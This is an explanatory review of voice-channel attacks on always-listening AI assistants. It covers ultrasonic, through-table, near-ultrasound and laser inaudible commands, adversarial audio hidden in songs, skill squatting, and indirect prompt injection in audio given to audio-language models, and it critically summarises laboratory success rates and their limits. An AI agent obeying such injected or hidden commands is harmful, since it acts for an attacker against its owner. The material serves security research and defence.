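# Voice-channel attacks on always-listening AI assistants that can act

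## How a voice assistant hears, understands and acts

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or carries them out. Familiar examples such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant run on phones, watches and home speakers whose microphones stay on. The first versions mostly played music, set timers and looked things up. Newer ones use large language models and can send messages, spend money and operate devices in the home. An assistant that can act on spoken requests through other software is called a voice agent. A voice-channel attack is an attempt to use the microphone, or the words the system recognises, to make it do something its owner did not ask for. A television or a stray word can have the same effect without an attacker.

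### From microphone to message

Suppose someone says "Alexa, text Sam that I am late". "Alexa" is the wake word, the word or phrase that makes a device start treating speech as a request. Until it detects the wake word, the device processes sound continuously but, by default, doesn't send any of it elsewhere.

Apple's *Hey Siri* (2017) describes the iPhone's detector. A small neural network on a low-power chip processes about a fifth of a second of sound at a time and estimates the probability that each of about twenty speech sounds is present. A second step adds up these estimates in the order in which the sounds occur in the phrase. If the total passes a threshold, the phone's main processor starts up and runs a larger network on the same audio. Amazon runs its second check in its data centres. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the speaker starts streaming audio when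 it detects the wake word, and the stream stops if the more powerful software in the data centre does not detect the word too.

The rest of the sentence then goes to a speech recogniser, software that turns sound into text. *SoK* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on voice systems, divides this work into four blocks. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal. A front end filters out noise and digitises what remains. A third block reduces the signal to features, typically how its energy is spread across frequencies from moment to moment. The fourth block, a trained model, assigns words to those features.

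Once it has the text, the assistant must determine what kind of request this is (a message), who should get it (Sam) and what it should contain. In a system with a language model, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. Here the call would specify the messaging function, the recipient and the message. One spoken sentence can lead to several calls. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, the language-model version of its assistant, in February 2025, it gave the example of a request to book a lunch table and then text the plan to a friend.

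People also change their minds halfway through a sentence ("text Sam, no, Alex"), and some systems begin preparing a tool call before the speaker has finished. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request ready to run. A misheard word does no harm until that point, after which somebody has to cancel the action or repair the result. An assistant can also choose the right tool and still fail the task. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 100 recordings from 12 speakers, run with simulated services, on which one model scored 0.876 out of 1 for choosing the right tools but completed only 60 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt.

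### Transcript or sound

The chain just described, with its separate recogniser, is the older design. The newer one uses an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input, without a transcript. Some of these models cut sound into discrete tokens, much as a text model cuts up words; others convert acoustic features into the numerical form the model uses for text, and a few do both. Developers can currently choose between designs, and OpenAI's programming guide *Voice agents* describes three: a chained pipeline, a single model that handles speech and tool calls in one session, and an intermediate design in which a live speech model passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

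A transcript discards tone of voice, overlapping speech and background sound, but developers can read it. A program can also store the text, run a policy check on it and stop if the check fails. An audio-language model can keep the acoustic detail, but when the same model also chooses the action, there may be no intermediate text to inspect, which makes it harder to trace the source of a wrong decision.

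It is unclear whether current models make much use of the extra detail. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four speech models with transcript-based chains. For the three models with public weights, Billa built a chain around the same underlying language model, so that any difference in behaviour would come from how sound was handled. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain. When both got a story wrong on a news-sorting task, they gave the same wrong label 96 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its chain. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where tone ought to help, the three open models scored between 30 and 44 per cent, against about 52 per cent for the strongest chain. Noise also hurt the speech models more than the chains. On a sentiment task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the strongest chain by 2 percentage points in quiet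 conditions but trailed it by 5.6 when background chatter was as loud as the speech.

These models are small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that receives the audio of a voice will use it to detect that the wrong person is speaking, or that the voice is coming from a television.

### Who spoke, and with what right

A microphone records speech near it, but the recording does not show whether the speaker had the right to give a command. The words "text Sam that I am late" are the same whether they come from the owner, a visitor, a child or a film. Anyone who plays a command to somebody else's device is relying on this limitation.

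Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that a speech recogniser is designed to even out the differences between people's voices as far as possible so that it can identify the words. Software that identifies speakers instead averages out the words and keeps what is distinctive about the voice. An assistant with only a speech recogniser has therefore discarded most of its evidence about who is speaking by the time it chooses an action.

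Manufacturers offer speaker verification, a check on whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, but they added it largely as a convenience. Apple designed its always-on detector to respond to anyone nearby who said the trigger phrase, and added voice enrolment to make false triggers less annoying. Google warns users of its Voice Match feature that a person with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view a calendar. If nobody has linked a voice and whoever set up the device has allowed personal results, anyone can access those results. Even with Voice Match on, other people who speak to a shared device may be able to use the owner's linked music and video services, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

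Even perfect speaker recognition would not close the gap either. Xu and colleagues separate recognising a speaker from authorising an action, since a correctly identified person may not be authorised to give that instruction. A recording of the owner also carries the owner's voice, so researchers study liveness detection, which checks whether speech comes from a person present or from a loudspeaker.

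### The wake-word trade-off

The wake word is therefore the gate that most spoken requests have to pass, and its detector responds to sound alone. The detector produces a score, and the assistant activates if the score reaches a threshold the manufacturer picks. The two possible errors are a false wake, when the assistant activates although nobody said the wake word, and a missed request, when a genuine attempt fails. Apple measures false wakes per hour of sound and missed requests as a share of genuine attempts. For any given detector, a higher threshold reduces false wakes but increases missed requests.

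In a hypothetical household, the device picks up 70 hours of talk and television and receives 140 genuine requests each week.

| Setting | False wakes per week | Missed requests per week |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: one false wake per 10 hours, 2% of requests missed | 7 | about 3 |
| High threshold: one false wake per 100 hours, 10% of requests missed | 0.7 | 14 |
| Low threshold, then a second check that rejects 90% of false wakes and 2% of genuine requests | 0.7 | 5 to 6 |

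Raising the threshold from low to high prevents about six false wakes a week, but the household has to repeat eleven more requests. People notice every missed request and may never notice a false wake, so manufacturers probably face commercial pressure to keep the threshold low. The third row shows why manufacturers stack several detectors, though 0.7 false wakes a week still remain, which is 36 a year in one home and 700,000 a week across a million such homes.

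Rates this low are also hard to measure. Apple tested on thousands of hours of recordings because it wanted to estimate rates as low as one false alarm a week, and at that rate a thousand hours of audio would contain only about six false alarms.

In a later article Apple describes a longer sequence: a sensitive first detector, a stricter checker, speaker identification on personal devices, and finally an analysis of the whole utterance to judge whether the person was addressing Siri. The last stage helps with similar-sounding words such as "seriously", and with people talking about Siri rather than to it. Other features relax the wake-word requirement. Alexa's Follow Up Mode, which Amazon turns on when a customer joins Alexa+, accepts further requests for a while without the wake word, and Amazon concedes that it can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

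Adjusting the detector's threshold doesn't solve the problem of a real wake word coming from the wrong source. Amazon counts an "Alexa" on the radio as a false wake, even though the detector correctly recognized the word.

### Four ways in

An inaudible command travels on a signal that people cannot hear but a microphone picks up as speech. The weakness is in the microphone hardware, so the later stages receive what looks like an ordinary request. The attacker is nearby, or has placed equipment nearby, because the signal weakens with distance.

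Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a model recognises something in it that a human listener does not. People in the room can hear the sound, but it seems to be music, noise or the soundtrack of a video, so they have no reason to think it is a command. The attack exploits a weakness in the trained model. The attacker typically makes media, can be in another country, and can reach many devices with one file. Chang and colleagues group adversarial audio and inaudible commands under the term "hidden voice command", since in both the machine recognises something that people do not. The two need different repairs, though, because a better microphone may stop an inaudible command but will not stop a model from misinterpreting a song.

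The third way, skill squatting, uses the owner's ordinary speech. A skill is a third-party voice app, usually opened by saying its name. The attacker publishes a skill with a name that makes it likely to open when a user asks for a different one, so the owner makes a deliberate request and the wrong company's software answers. The attacker never has to come near the house. When a user does not name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several skills and launch the one it judges best able to respond.

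Ordinary speech can also wake an assistant by accident, with no attacker involved. The name "Alex" can wake an Alexa device, and Li and colleagues describe Siri starting up when somebody nearby said "Are you serious?" Most accidental activations have no further effect. But the assistant treats whatever it hears next as a request, and if those words happen to resemble one, the resulting action has the same effect as if somebody had planned it.

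### Instructions hidden in material

People give audio-language models recordings to work on as well as requests to carry out. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who controls the whole input and usually wants to get round the model's safety training. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who can tamper with the material but can neither see nor change what the user asks for. For example, a user who asks for a transcript of a meeting might be the victim of such an attack, unknowingly giving the model a recording in which one participant's audio carries instructions meant for it.

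The indirect form matters most for an assistant that acts on its owner's behalf. An older assistant treats whatever follows the wake word as a request, so an attacker has to imitate a request. Chen and colleagues point out that sound can be both data and instruction to an audio-language model, which does not firmly separate the two.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers test some attacks over the air, through a loudspeaker and a microphone, and others by feeding the system a file. The difference is large because rooms add echo and noise. Chang and colleagues tabulated 18 attacks and classed nine as physical only, five as digital only and four as both.

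In device experiments, researchers direct a signal at a real phone or speaker and report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker wanted. That rate holds for that device at that distance in that room. Model tests run attacks directly on a speech recogniser or an audio-language model, and can show that the model is vulnerable even if nobody has shown that the sound would work when played in a real room. To measure accidental activation, researchers run ordinary devices next to television or recorded speech and count the wakes, which gives a rate for those devices and that material. Audits of app stores collect the names of published skills or submit test skills for review. They can establish that confusable names exist and that the store allows them, but not that any customer has opened the wrong skill. Incident records, such as press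 reports and company statements, prove that something has happened outside a laboratory, but they cannot give a frequency because they omit cases nobody noticed. Defence tests measure how many attacks a safeguard stops and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks or flags. A good score against known attacks is weak evidence that the safeguard would stop an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

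## Laboratory tests of commands people cannot hear

Since 2017, several research groups have aimed inaudible signals at ordinary phones and home speakers and recorded whether the assistant obeyed. Most used ultrasound, sound too high-pitched for people to hear. In theory, ultrasound should not affect an assistant, because speech recognisers don't need it and the devices normally have a filter meant to remove it.

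### How ultrasound becomes speech

An ideal microphone is linear, meaning its electrical output is proportional to the sound pressure that reaches it. When two tones arrive together, it outputs only those two tones. Real microphones and their built-in amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, so they add new tones that were not in the air. One of these has a frequency equal to the difference between the original two. Two tones far above the range of hearing can be close enough in frequency for that difference to fall within the range of the human voice.

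Speech is a changing mixture of many tones, so an attacker needs a band of ultrasonic frequencies whose differences reproduce that mixture from moment to moment. Inside the device, the distortion produces a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies. Because the filter comes later in the circuit, it removes the ultrasound as intended but lets the copy through to the speech recogniser.

According to *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on protecting voice assistants, a filter in front of the amplifier would reduce the problem, but changing commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult.

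### DolphinAttack

Zhang, Yan and colleagues ran the founding experiment, *DolphinAttack* (2017). They first checked the effect on two common types of microphone by playing ultrasound that carried a single low tone, which appeared in the output of both. They then tested 16 models of device with seven speech recognisers between them, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The devices included iPhones, Android phones, an Apple Watch, a Windows laptop, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car.

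Every device except the car stood on a laboratory table with its microphone facing the loudspeaker, and the background noise was about as loud as in an office. In one test the researchers woke the assistant by hand and then played an inaudible command. In the other they played an inaudible wake word without touching the device. They counted an attempt as successful only if the recogniser got every word right.

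Every device that accepts a spoken wake word woke up, and only the iPhone 6 Plus failed to recognise the command that followed. The researchers started a video call from an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode, played music on the Echo and interfered with the car's navigation.

The distances were short and varied widely. Full commands worked from up to 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s and 165 centimetres on the Echo, but only 18 centimetres on an iPhone 7 Plus and 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s. All the iPhones ran Siri, so the assistant's software cannot account for most of the spread, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to differences in microphones, amplifiers and filters. Software did have some effect, since on the same model of iPhone, Siri recognised commands at 30 centimetres and Google's Chrome browser at 16.

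Background noise interfered more with longer phrases. With recorded noise playing, an Apple Watch responded to the inaudible wake word every time at office and café levels and 90 per cent of the time at street level. A command to switch on airplane mode worked 100 per cent of the time at office level, 80 per cent at café level and 30 per cent at street level. Language made little difference. At 20 centimetres, with ten tries per phrase in each of five languages, the average success rate was at least 96 per cent for every phrase.

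Most of these results came from bench equipment. A version small enough to carry past a victim had a range of 27 centimetres. *POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands*, from the same year, describes separate experiments that attacked an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres away.

### Across a room

Because the distortion in a microphone is weak, a distant attacker needs a loud signal. But Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that loudspeakers distort in the same way as microphones. A loudspeaker playing ultrasound at high power turns some of it into audible speech, and people nearby hear the command. Earlier attackers avoided this by keeping the power low, so they had to stay close to the target.

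Roy and colleagues built a large loudspeaker array that kept the leakage 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing. They sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S6 and an iPhone 5s, in a shared laboratory and an open corridor, while other loudspeakers imitated the noises of a home or office. On average, half the attempts to wake a device succeeded at 24 feet (7.3 metres), and the Samsung phone reached 30 feet. Whole commands had a slightly shorter range because the recogniser had to identify every word correctly.

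The paper opens with a scenario in which an attacker parked in the street silently controls the speakers in nearby houses. The results support this only for houses with open windows. The attack failed when the researchers closed the doors and windows, and they did not determine whether a stronger signal would get through.

By 2025 a similar range was possible with equipment that fits in a travel bag. Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, used acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape lets them block some sounds and concentrate others. They tested 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro, a fifth-generation Echo Dot and phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei, with 30 tries on each. The average attack success rate was 76 per cent at 8.85 metres. The iPhone 14 Pro was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding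 90 per cent of the time at 9.2 metres.

This group also tested the attack in conditions closer to ordinary life. It worked at 8.6 metres between two buildings in light wind. When volunteers walked slowly with the phone in hand, at least half the tries succeeded at distances of up to 6.2 metres on average. That average fell to 4.1 metres when they walked briskly with the phone in a pocket. A person pacing back and forth across the path reduced the range on the iPhone 14 Pro to 7.6 metres. Walls, windows and curtains were a more serious obstacle. Ning and colleagues concede that these barriers weaken the signal, so their device has difficulty with targets in enclosed spaces.

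They also asked 42 volunteers, aged 8 to 30, to listen for the attack in a very quiet room. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds, but only within half a metre of the device. Including children made sense because they tend to hear higher pitches than adults.

In Ning and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, a later version of DolphinAttack had the longest ultrasonic range, reaching 19.8 metres against an iPhone X and 10 metres against an iPhone SE. It needed bulky equipment with an external power supply.

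### Through the table

Ultrasound also travels through solids, including the tables where people leave their phones. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) fixed a small transmitter to a tabletop so that the vibrations passed through the table into the phone. To confirm that the signal came through the table, they plugged a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. An attack through the air then failed, but the attack through the table still worked.

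The researchers tested 17 phones at 30 centimetres, on glass and on steel. The attack worked on 15 of them, eleven running Google Assistant and four iPhones. The two that resisted, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both have curved backs. When the researchers installed the same operating system on the Samsung and on a vulnerable Xiaomi phone, the Samsung still resisted and the Xiaomi still obeyed, which suggests that the Samsung's body protects it rather than its software. Zhang and colleagues had cited the iPhone 6 Plus as proof that a microphone can resist inaudible commands, but the same model obeyed commands sent through a table, so a phone that resists such commands by one route may still accept them by another.

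The table affected the results as much as the phone did. The attack worked every time on a Google Pixel at the far end of a 30-foot aluminium strip, the longest the researchers could buy. It stopped working at 42 to 50 centimetres on fibreboard, a common material for cheap desks, and failed altogether on a plastic table. Ordinary phone cases made little difference, but three sheets of paper under the phone lowered the success rate to 75 per cent, and a tablecloth with a non-woven backing stopped the attack completely.

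Background noise disrupted this attack less than it did DolphinAttack, since most of the signal's energy stays in the table. In noise as loud as a busy restaurant, the attack still worked on a Pixel 80 per cent of the time. DolphinAttack worked on an Apple Watch 30 per cent of the time at the same noise level, though the two studies used different devices and commands. When the researchers dictated a text message by ultrasound, conversation louder than 65 decibels close to the phone almost always ended up in the message too.

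Earlier experiments had only sent commands. Yan and colleagues added a hidden microphone to pick up the assistant's answers, so they could carry on an exchange with it. In their demonstrations, one phone read out a one-time passcode from a text message, and another placed a call in which a synthetic copy of the owner's voice spoke to a friend. Whether the owner would notice depends partly on the volume. At the three lowest settings, the assistant's spoken replies faded into the background noise of a quiet laboratory beyond about 50 centimetres. In a small laboratory test, five volunteers who were not looking at their screens neither heard nor felt anything.

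In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) again sent commands through tables, this time to newer phones, including an iPhone 13, a Samsung S24 and a Huawei Mate X6. They adapted the signal to the table and compared their attack with SurfingAttack. Across six phones, the new attack's median success rate at waking the assistant was above 89.8 per cent, while SurfingAttack's did not exceed 74 per cent. For full commands, such as turning on the camera, the new attack's success rate stayed above 82.8 per cent. Half of the commands worked at 158 centimetres on wood and at 113 centimetres on fibreboard.

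With the stronger of two signals, the success rate on a wooden board fell from 84 per cent when the board was 10 millimetres thick to about 33 per cent at 20 millimetres, which is closer to the thickness of many dining tables.

The rerun is also a rare check on an older result, which it only partly reproduced. On fibreboard, SurfingAttack reached 45 centimetres in 2025, much as it had in 2020. On steel it reached 49 centimetres, whereas in the original test it worked across the full 95 centimetres of the table. On plastic, where it had failed in 2020, it reached 55 centimetres. The two teams used different plates, phones and equipment, any of which might explain the differences.

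### Light and near-ultrasound

A microphone can also respond to light. *Light Commands* (Sugawara et al., 2020) showed that a laser beam whose brightness varies with a spoken command makes a microphone produce an electrical signal as if it had picked up the voice. The method has by far the longest reach in this group, 110 metres according to Liu and colleagues, but the equipment is expensive and the beam needs a clear line to the microphone. Because the method doesn't use sound, a microphone that did not respond to ultrasound at all could still be vulnerable.

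More people can attempt an attack with near-ultrasound, at the upper edge of human hearing, because ordinary loudspeakers can play it. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes commands that are inaudible and, like commands hidden in media, can be delivered remotely. The project's web page, *What is NUIT?*, describes a sound clip that can arrive over the internet and play through the victim's own loudspeaker, so the attacker does not have to be nearby or supply the equipment. The target can be the assistant on that device or on a second one, and the page lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana.

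Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an online video might carry inaudible commands to devices near the viewer. In their own tests, they avoided frequencies near the upper limit of human hearing because they expected recognisers to fail on the resulting commands and because children can hear those frequencies. NUIT contradicts the first reason, but the second still matters in a home with children. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) has since used near-ultrasound against language models that accept speech, and notes that earlier attacks concentrated on short commands and changes to transcripts.

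### The ultrasound tests compared

| Study | Route | Reach in the test | Clear path needed? | Devices | Could people nearby notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2017 | Air | 4 to 175 cm for a full command | Yes | 16 models, including phones, an Echo and a car | Yes, the device responded aloud or on screen |
| Roy and colleagues, 2018 | Air | 7.3 m on average, with half of wake attempts succeeding | Yes; closed doors and windows stopped it | Echo and two phones | The command stayed below the threshold of hearing |
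| Yan and colleagues, 2020 | Table | 42 to 50 cm on fibreboard, 9 m on an aluminium strip | No | 17 phones, of which 15 obeyed | Five volunteers not looking at their screens noticed nothing |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Table | 113 to 158 cm, with half of commands succeeding | No | Six phones | No listener test |
| Ning and colleagues, 2025 | Air | 8.85 m, with 76% average success | Largely; a passer-by or a pocket only shortened the range | 12 phones and speakers | A few of 42 listeners heard faint sounds within 50 cm |

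The distances are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the farthest point at which a device got every word right, while Roy and colleagues recorded the point at which half of the attempts to wake it worked. Many of the rates are also based on only 10, 20 or 30 tries. An attack that works 86 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 20 of 20 tries about one time in twenty.

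The device-by-device results do not separate locked phones from unlocked ones. This is a serious omission for judging harm, because an assistant may understand a command and still refuse to carry it out until someone unlocks the phone. Zhang and colleagues counted a correct transcript as success, which proves that the assistant recognized the command but not that the command would have taken effect on a phone as its owner normally leaves it.

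### Old phones, new phones and occupied homes

The strongest finding is that the weakness persists across manufacturers and over time. The vulnerable devices come from at least nine manufacturers, run several assistants, and range from the iPhone 4s of 2011 to phones released in 2024. Liu and colleagues found that their attack performed similarly on the Samsung S24 and the S6, released nine years earlier. Google's Pixel 3 carried out inaudible commands in three of the five studies, whether they were sent through tables or through the air. Results would not recur like this across makers if the fault lay in one company's speech recogniser, which a software update could have fixed. Some phones do resist attacks by some routes, so better hardware is possible. It is hard to tell from these tests whether any manufacturer has set out to build it, because a phone's shape can protect it by accident.

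There is much less evidence on how often an attack would succeed in an occupied home. The rates in the table apply only when a transmitter is already within a few metres of the phone or under the table it rests on, and nobody is using the phone or watching its screen. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had studied the same model of device beforehand, and both their team and Yan's worked out the most effective signal for each device. For phones that check whose voice says the wake word, the later researchers assumed that the attacker had a convincing imitation of the owner's voice. Such imitations have become easier to obtain, and Liu and colleagues needed about five seconds of recorded speech to make one.

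Each of these assumptions may be reasonable for a determined attacker with a particular victim in mind, but all of them hold at once in only a small share of everyday situations. Multiplying a laboratory success rate by the number of phones in use would give a meaningless total, because the experiments did not measure how often these conditions occur together.

The newest models in these five studies, the Samsung S24 and the Huawei Mate X6, date from 2024, and the newest iPhone is the 14 Pro from 2022, so the results are less direct evidence about phones and speakers on sale in 2026. Many current devices probably still turn ultrasound into speech, because a change of assistant software, such as the move to language models, would not by itself fix the microphone. The distance at which an attack would work is harder to predict. In the first study, the maximum distance for Siri varied from 4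 to 175 centimetres depending on the Apple device, and nobody could have predicted those figures from the assistant or the age of the phone.

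## Laboratory tests of altered sound against speech recognisers

Adversarial audio, unlike ultrasound, is audible, and it works because people and a trained model can interpret the same sound differently. In some experiments, listeners heard a burst of noise that the speech recogniser recognised as a command. In others, researchers changed a song or a spoken sentence so slightly that people still heard the original, while the recogniser produced different text.

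People and speech recognisers can interpret the same sound differently because they use different parts of it. A recogniser works only from the features it extracts, so two sounds with the same features produce the same text even if they sound quite different to a person. Small changes that a listener would overlook can also have a large effect on the trained model's output.

### Garbling and control

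An attacker may try to make the recogniser get the words wrong, which Chang and colleagues class as denial of service. An attacker may also try to make it produce a particular sentence, which they class as "targeted control of service".

Let x be the original sound, y its correct transcript, δ the attacker's change and f the recogniser. To garble the transcript, the attacker needs only f(x + δ) ≠ y, which almost any wrong sentence satisfies. Controlling the transcript is much harder because it requires f(x + δ) = t, where t is the one sentence the attacker chose. To make an idle assistant act, t normally has to include the wake word and a complete command.

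Researchers usually measure garbling by the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says ten words and the recogniser replaces two and drops one, the rate is 30 per cent. A high rate means the garbling worked. In tests of control, researchers compare the transcript with the attacker's chosen sentence instead, so a low rate is good for the attacker, though a single wrong word can still spoil the command.

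For the owner of an assistant, garbling is mostly a nuisance, because the request fails or comes out wrong. Only control lets an outsider decide what the assistant does. Garbling can also protect speakers. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) alter speech so that commercial recognisers cannot easily transcribe it, as a defence against large-scale voice surveillance.

### From "cocaine noodles" to pop songs

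Early work aimed to control the assistant. Users of Google's assistant had noticed that it often mistook "cocaine noodles" for its wake word. In 2015 Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles*, tested whether an attacker could deliberately exploit such differences between human and machine hearing. Without knowing the internals of Google's recogniser, they stripped recorded commands of much of the acoustic detail that people rely on but a recogniser does not. They then played the results through loudspeakers to a Samsung phone 30 centimetres away, in a large and fairly quiet room.

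Every altered command the researchers selected worked on the phone, including ones that placed a call, sent a text message and opened a website. But two of the researchers had each listened to about 500 candidates, and the team had kept the ones that listeners found hardest to understand. More than 95 per cent of listeners transcribed the plain wake word perfectly, while the typical transcript of the altered version was completely wrong. Familiar words were easier to guess, and more people recognised "Facebook" than the name of a less popular website.

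*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test that some of the same researchers ran the next year. They again attacked Google's recogniser without knowing its internals, this time on two phones in a conference room, about three metres from the loudspeakers. They added recorded noise from places such as a casino, a classroom and a shopping mall. Paid participants recruited online transcribed the same commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript kept the meaning.

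| Command | Phones, plain version | Phones, altered version | Listeners, plain version | Listeners, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Switch on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call the emergency number | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Across all three commands, the alteration reduced the share of plays that the phones recognised correctly from 85 to 60 per cent, and the share of transcripts that listeners got right from 81 to about 41 per cent. The attack clearly succeeded only with the wake word. Listeners understood the altered emergency call better than the plain one, although the researchers had thought the altered version unintelligible when they chose it. The phones did not respond to anything played from more than 3.5 metres away.

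Carlini and colleagues then attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose internals they knew completely. Listeners made 377 transcripts of the attack sounds, and only one kept the meaning. One command worked 82 times out of 100 when played over the air from half a metre away. The conditions were very favourable, since the room had almost no background noise and the researchers had fitted the sound to one loudspeaker, which took 32 hours.

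Journalists also tried the clips made for Google's recogniser, with limited success, according to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017). The wake word worked best, but the recogniser transcribed a question about the user's location as "Frank Ocean", among other things. The journalists played YouTube recordings through laptops, which probably degraded the sound. An attacker who hid a command in an online video would have the same problem.

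In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, switched from using strange noises to making small changes to ordinary recordings. The Register's *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* (2018) reports that the altered waveform was 99.9 per cent identical to the original, and that the recogniser returned text the attackers had chosen. According to Discover's *You hear one thing, but the computer hears another*, the attack worked on all 100 clips in the test and could also hide text in classical music. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source recogniser, DeepSpeech. They knew all its internals and gave it the sounds as files, so their success rate does not apply to sound played in a room.

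In *CommanderSong*, from the same year, Yuan and colleagues embedded commands in songs and played them over the air to a recogniser built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi. They again had full knowledge of the model.

Later tests targeted commercial devices. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) played altered songs over the air to Google Assistant, a Google Home Mini, an Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, without knowing how any of them worked internally. They also tested IBM's recogniser by recording the played sound and submitting the recording. They tried ten commands on each of the five targets and report that 49 of the 50 (98 per cent) succeeded.

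That figure uses a generous definition of success, counting any command the device carried out at least twice in up to 30 plays. By a stricter measure, 38 of the 50 commands worked in more than a third of plays. In a separate comparison, the researchers played eight commands ten times each from 5 to 15 centimetres away. The altered songs worked in 46 of the 80 plays and ordinary synthetic speech in all 80. When the researchers simply mixed the spoken command into the song at about the same relative loudness, it worked in only 9 plays, all for one command. The devices were therefore responding to the alteration and not just to faint speech under the music.

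A success rate of one in three would matter less to an attacker who could broadcast a song to thousands of homes than to one with a single chance at a single victim, provided the attack worked at the distances and volumes found in those homes. The tests include only a few examples of range. One command worked on the Echo from 2 metres away, and another worked on Cortana from 50 centimetres.

### What survives a real room

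When an audio file is played to a recogniser in a room, the loudspeaker, the air, reflecting surfaces and the microphone each change the sound. Ordinary speech usually remains recognisable because its patterns are strong and the recogniser's training covers many variations of them. An adversarial change may depend on fine detail that echo blurs or noise masks. Researchers disagree about how much of the change's effect remains after playback.

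*Imperio* (2019) is among the more favourable results for attackers. It describes attacks on a Kaldi recogniser in a lecture room of about 77 square metres, a meeting room of 38 and an office of 31, using sounds prepared without measurements of those rooms. Results varied between rooms but stayed roughly within the range that simulations predicted. The lecture room had the most echo but, to the researchers' surprise, gave the best results. The researchers criticised most earlier demonstrations for suiting only a single fixed room or, like CommanderSong, being hard to reproduce elsewhere with a proven success rate.

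Four years later, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) reported a much weaker result in an office. The attack performed far worse there than in the simulated room, and most versions never produced the exact target phrase. The best version, whose assumptions about echo probably matched the office, succeeded in 8.4 per cent of plays. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time, so they account for nearly half of the successes if the team played each recording equally often.

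*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, March 2026) reports results that fall between these. Protopopov attacked wav2vec 2.0, an openly published recogniser, with full knowledge of the model. He played each version of the attack ten times through one portable loudspeaker and recorded it with one laptop's built-in microphone. Even with this knowledge, his best version produced the chosen sentence exactly in only four of ten plays. Versions prepared without allowing for room echo never did, and got more than 85 per cent of the words wrong. With only ten plays, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

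Exact transcription may be too strict a test for an assistant, however. In the Devil's Whisper experiments, Amazon's online transcription service recognised only four of the ten altered commands, while the Echo eventually carried out all ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Echo may use a different model, or a lower threshold for accepting a command. An assistant designed for a limited range of requests could plausibly recognise a command that a general transcription program would get wrong.

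Tests described as "over the air" also take place in very different settings. Those in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) used a real loudspeaker and microphone in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes. They left out most of what makes an attack difficult in a living room.

Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, argue that neglect of acoustics has distorted the field's view of the risk. They combined real-world tests with more than 8 million simulated evaluations, using wav2vec and Whisper, OpenAI's openly published recogniser. Attacks that took account of acoustics raised the word error rate by up to 94.5 per cent in relative terms. A rise of that size would take an error rate of 20 per cent to about 39 per cent.

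The result complicates the usual criticism that tests with files can exaggerate what would work in a room, because a poorly designed room test can also underestimate what a better-prepared attacker would achieve. Cullen and colleagues also propose two measures of the sound's strength relative to the background, one for how conspicuous it is at its source and one for its effect on the target. A single figure doesn't separate these, and a sound can be obvious to someone beside the loudspeaker but faint by the time it reaches the device. Their main result, like most of the 2026 work, is about garbling.

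In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a learned representation of the speech and rebuilt audible speech from it, rather than adding noise to a recording. For the over-the-air test, they played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45 per cent for the unaltered speech and 78.23 per cent for the altered speech. Because both versions went through the same loudspeaker and phones, playback alone cannot explain the difference.

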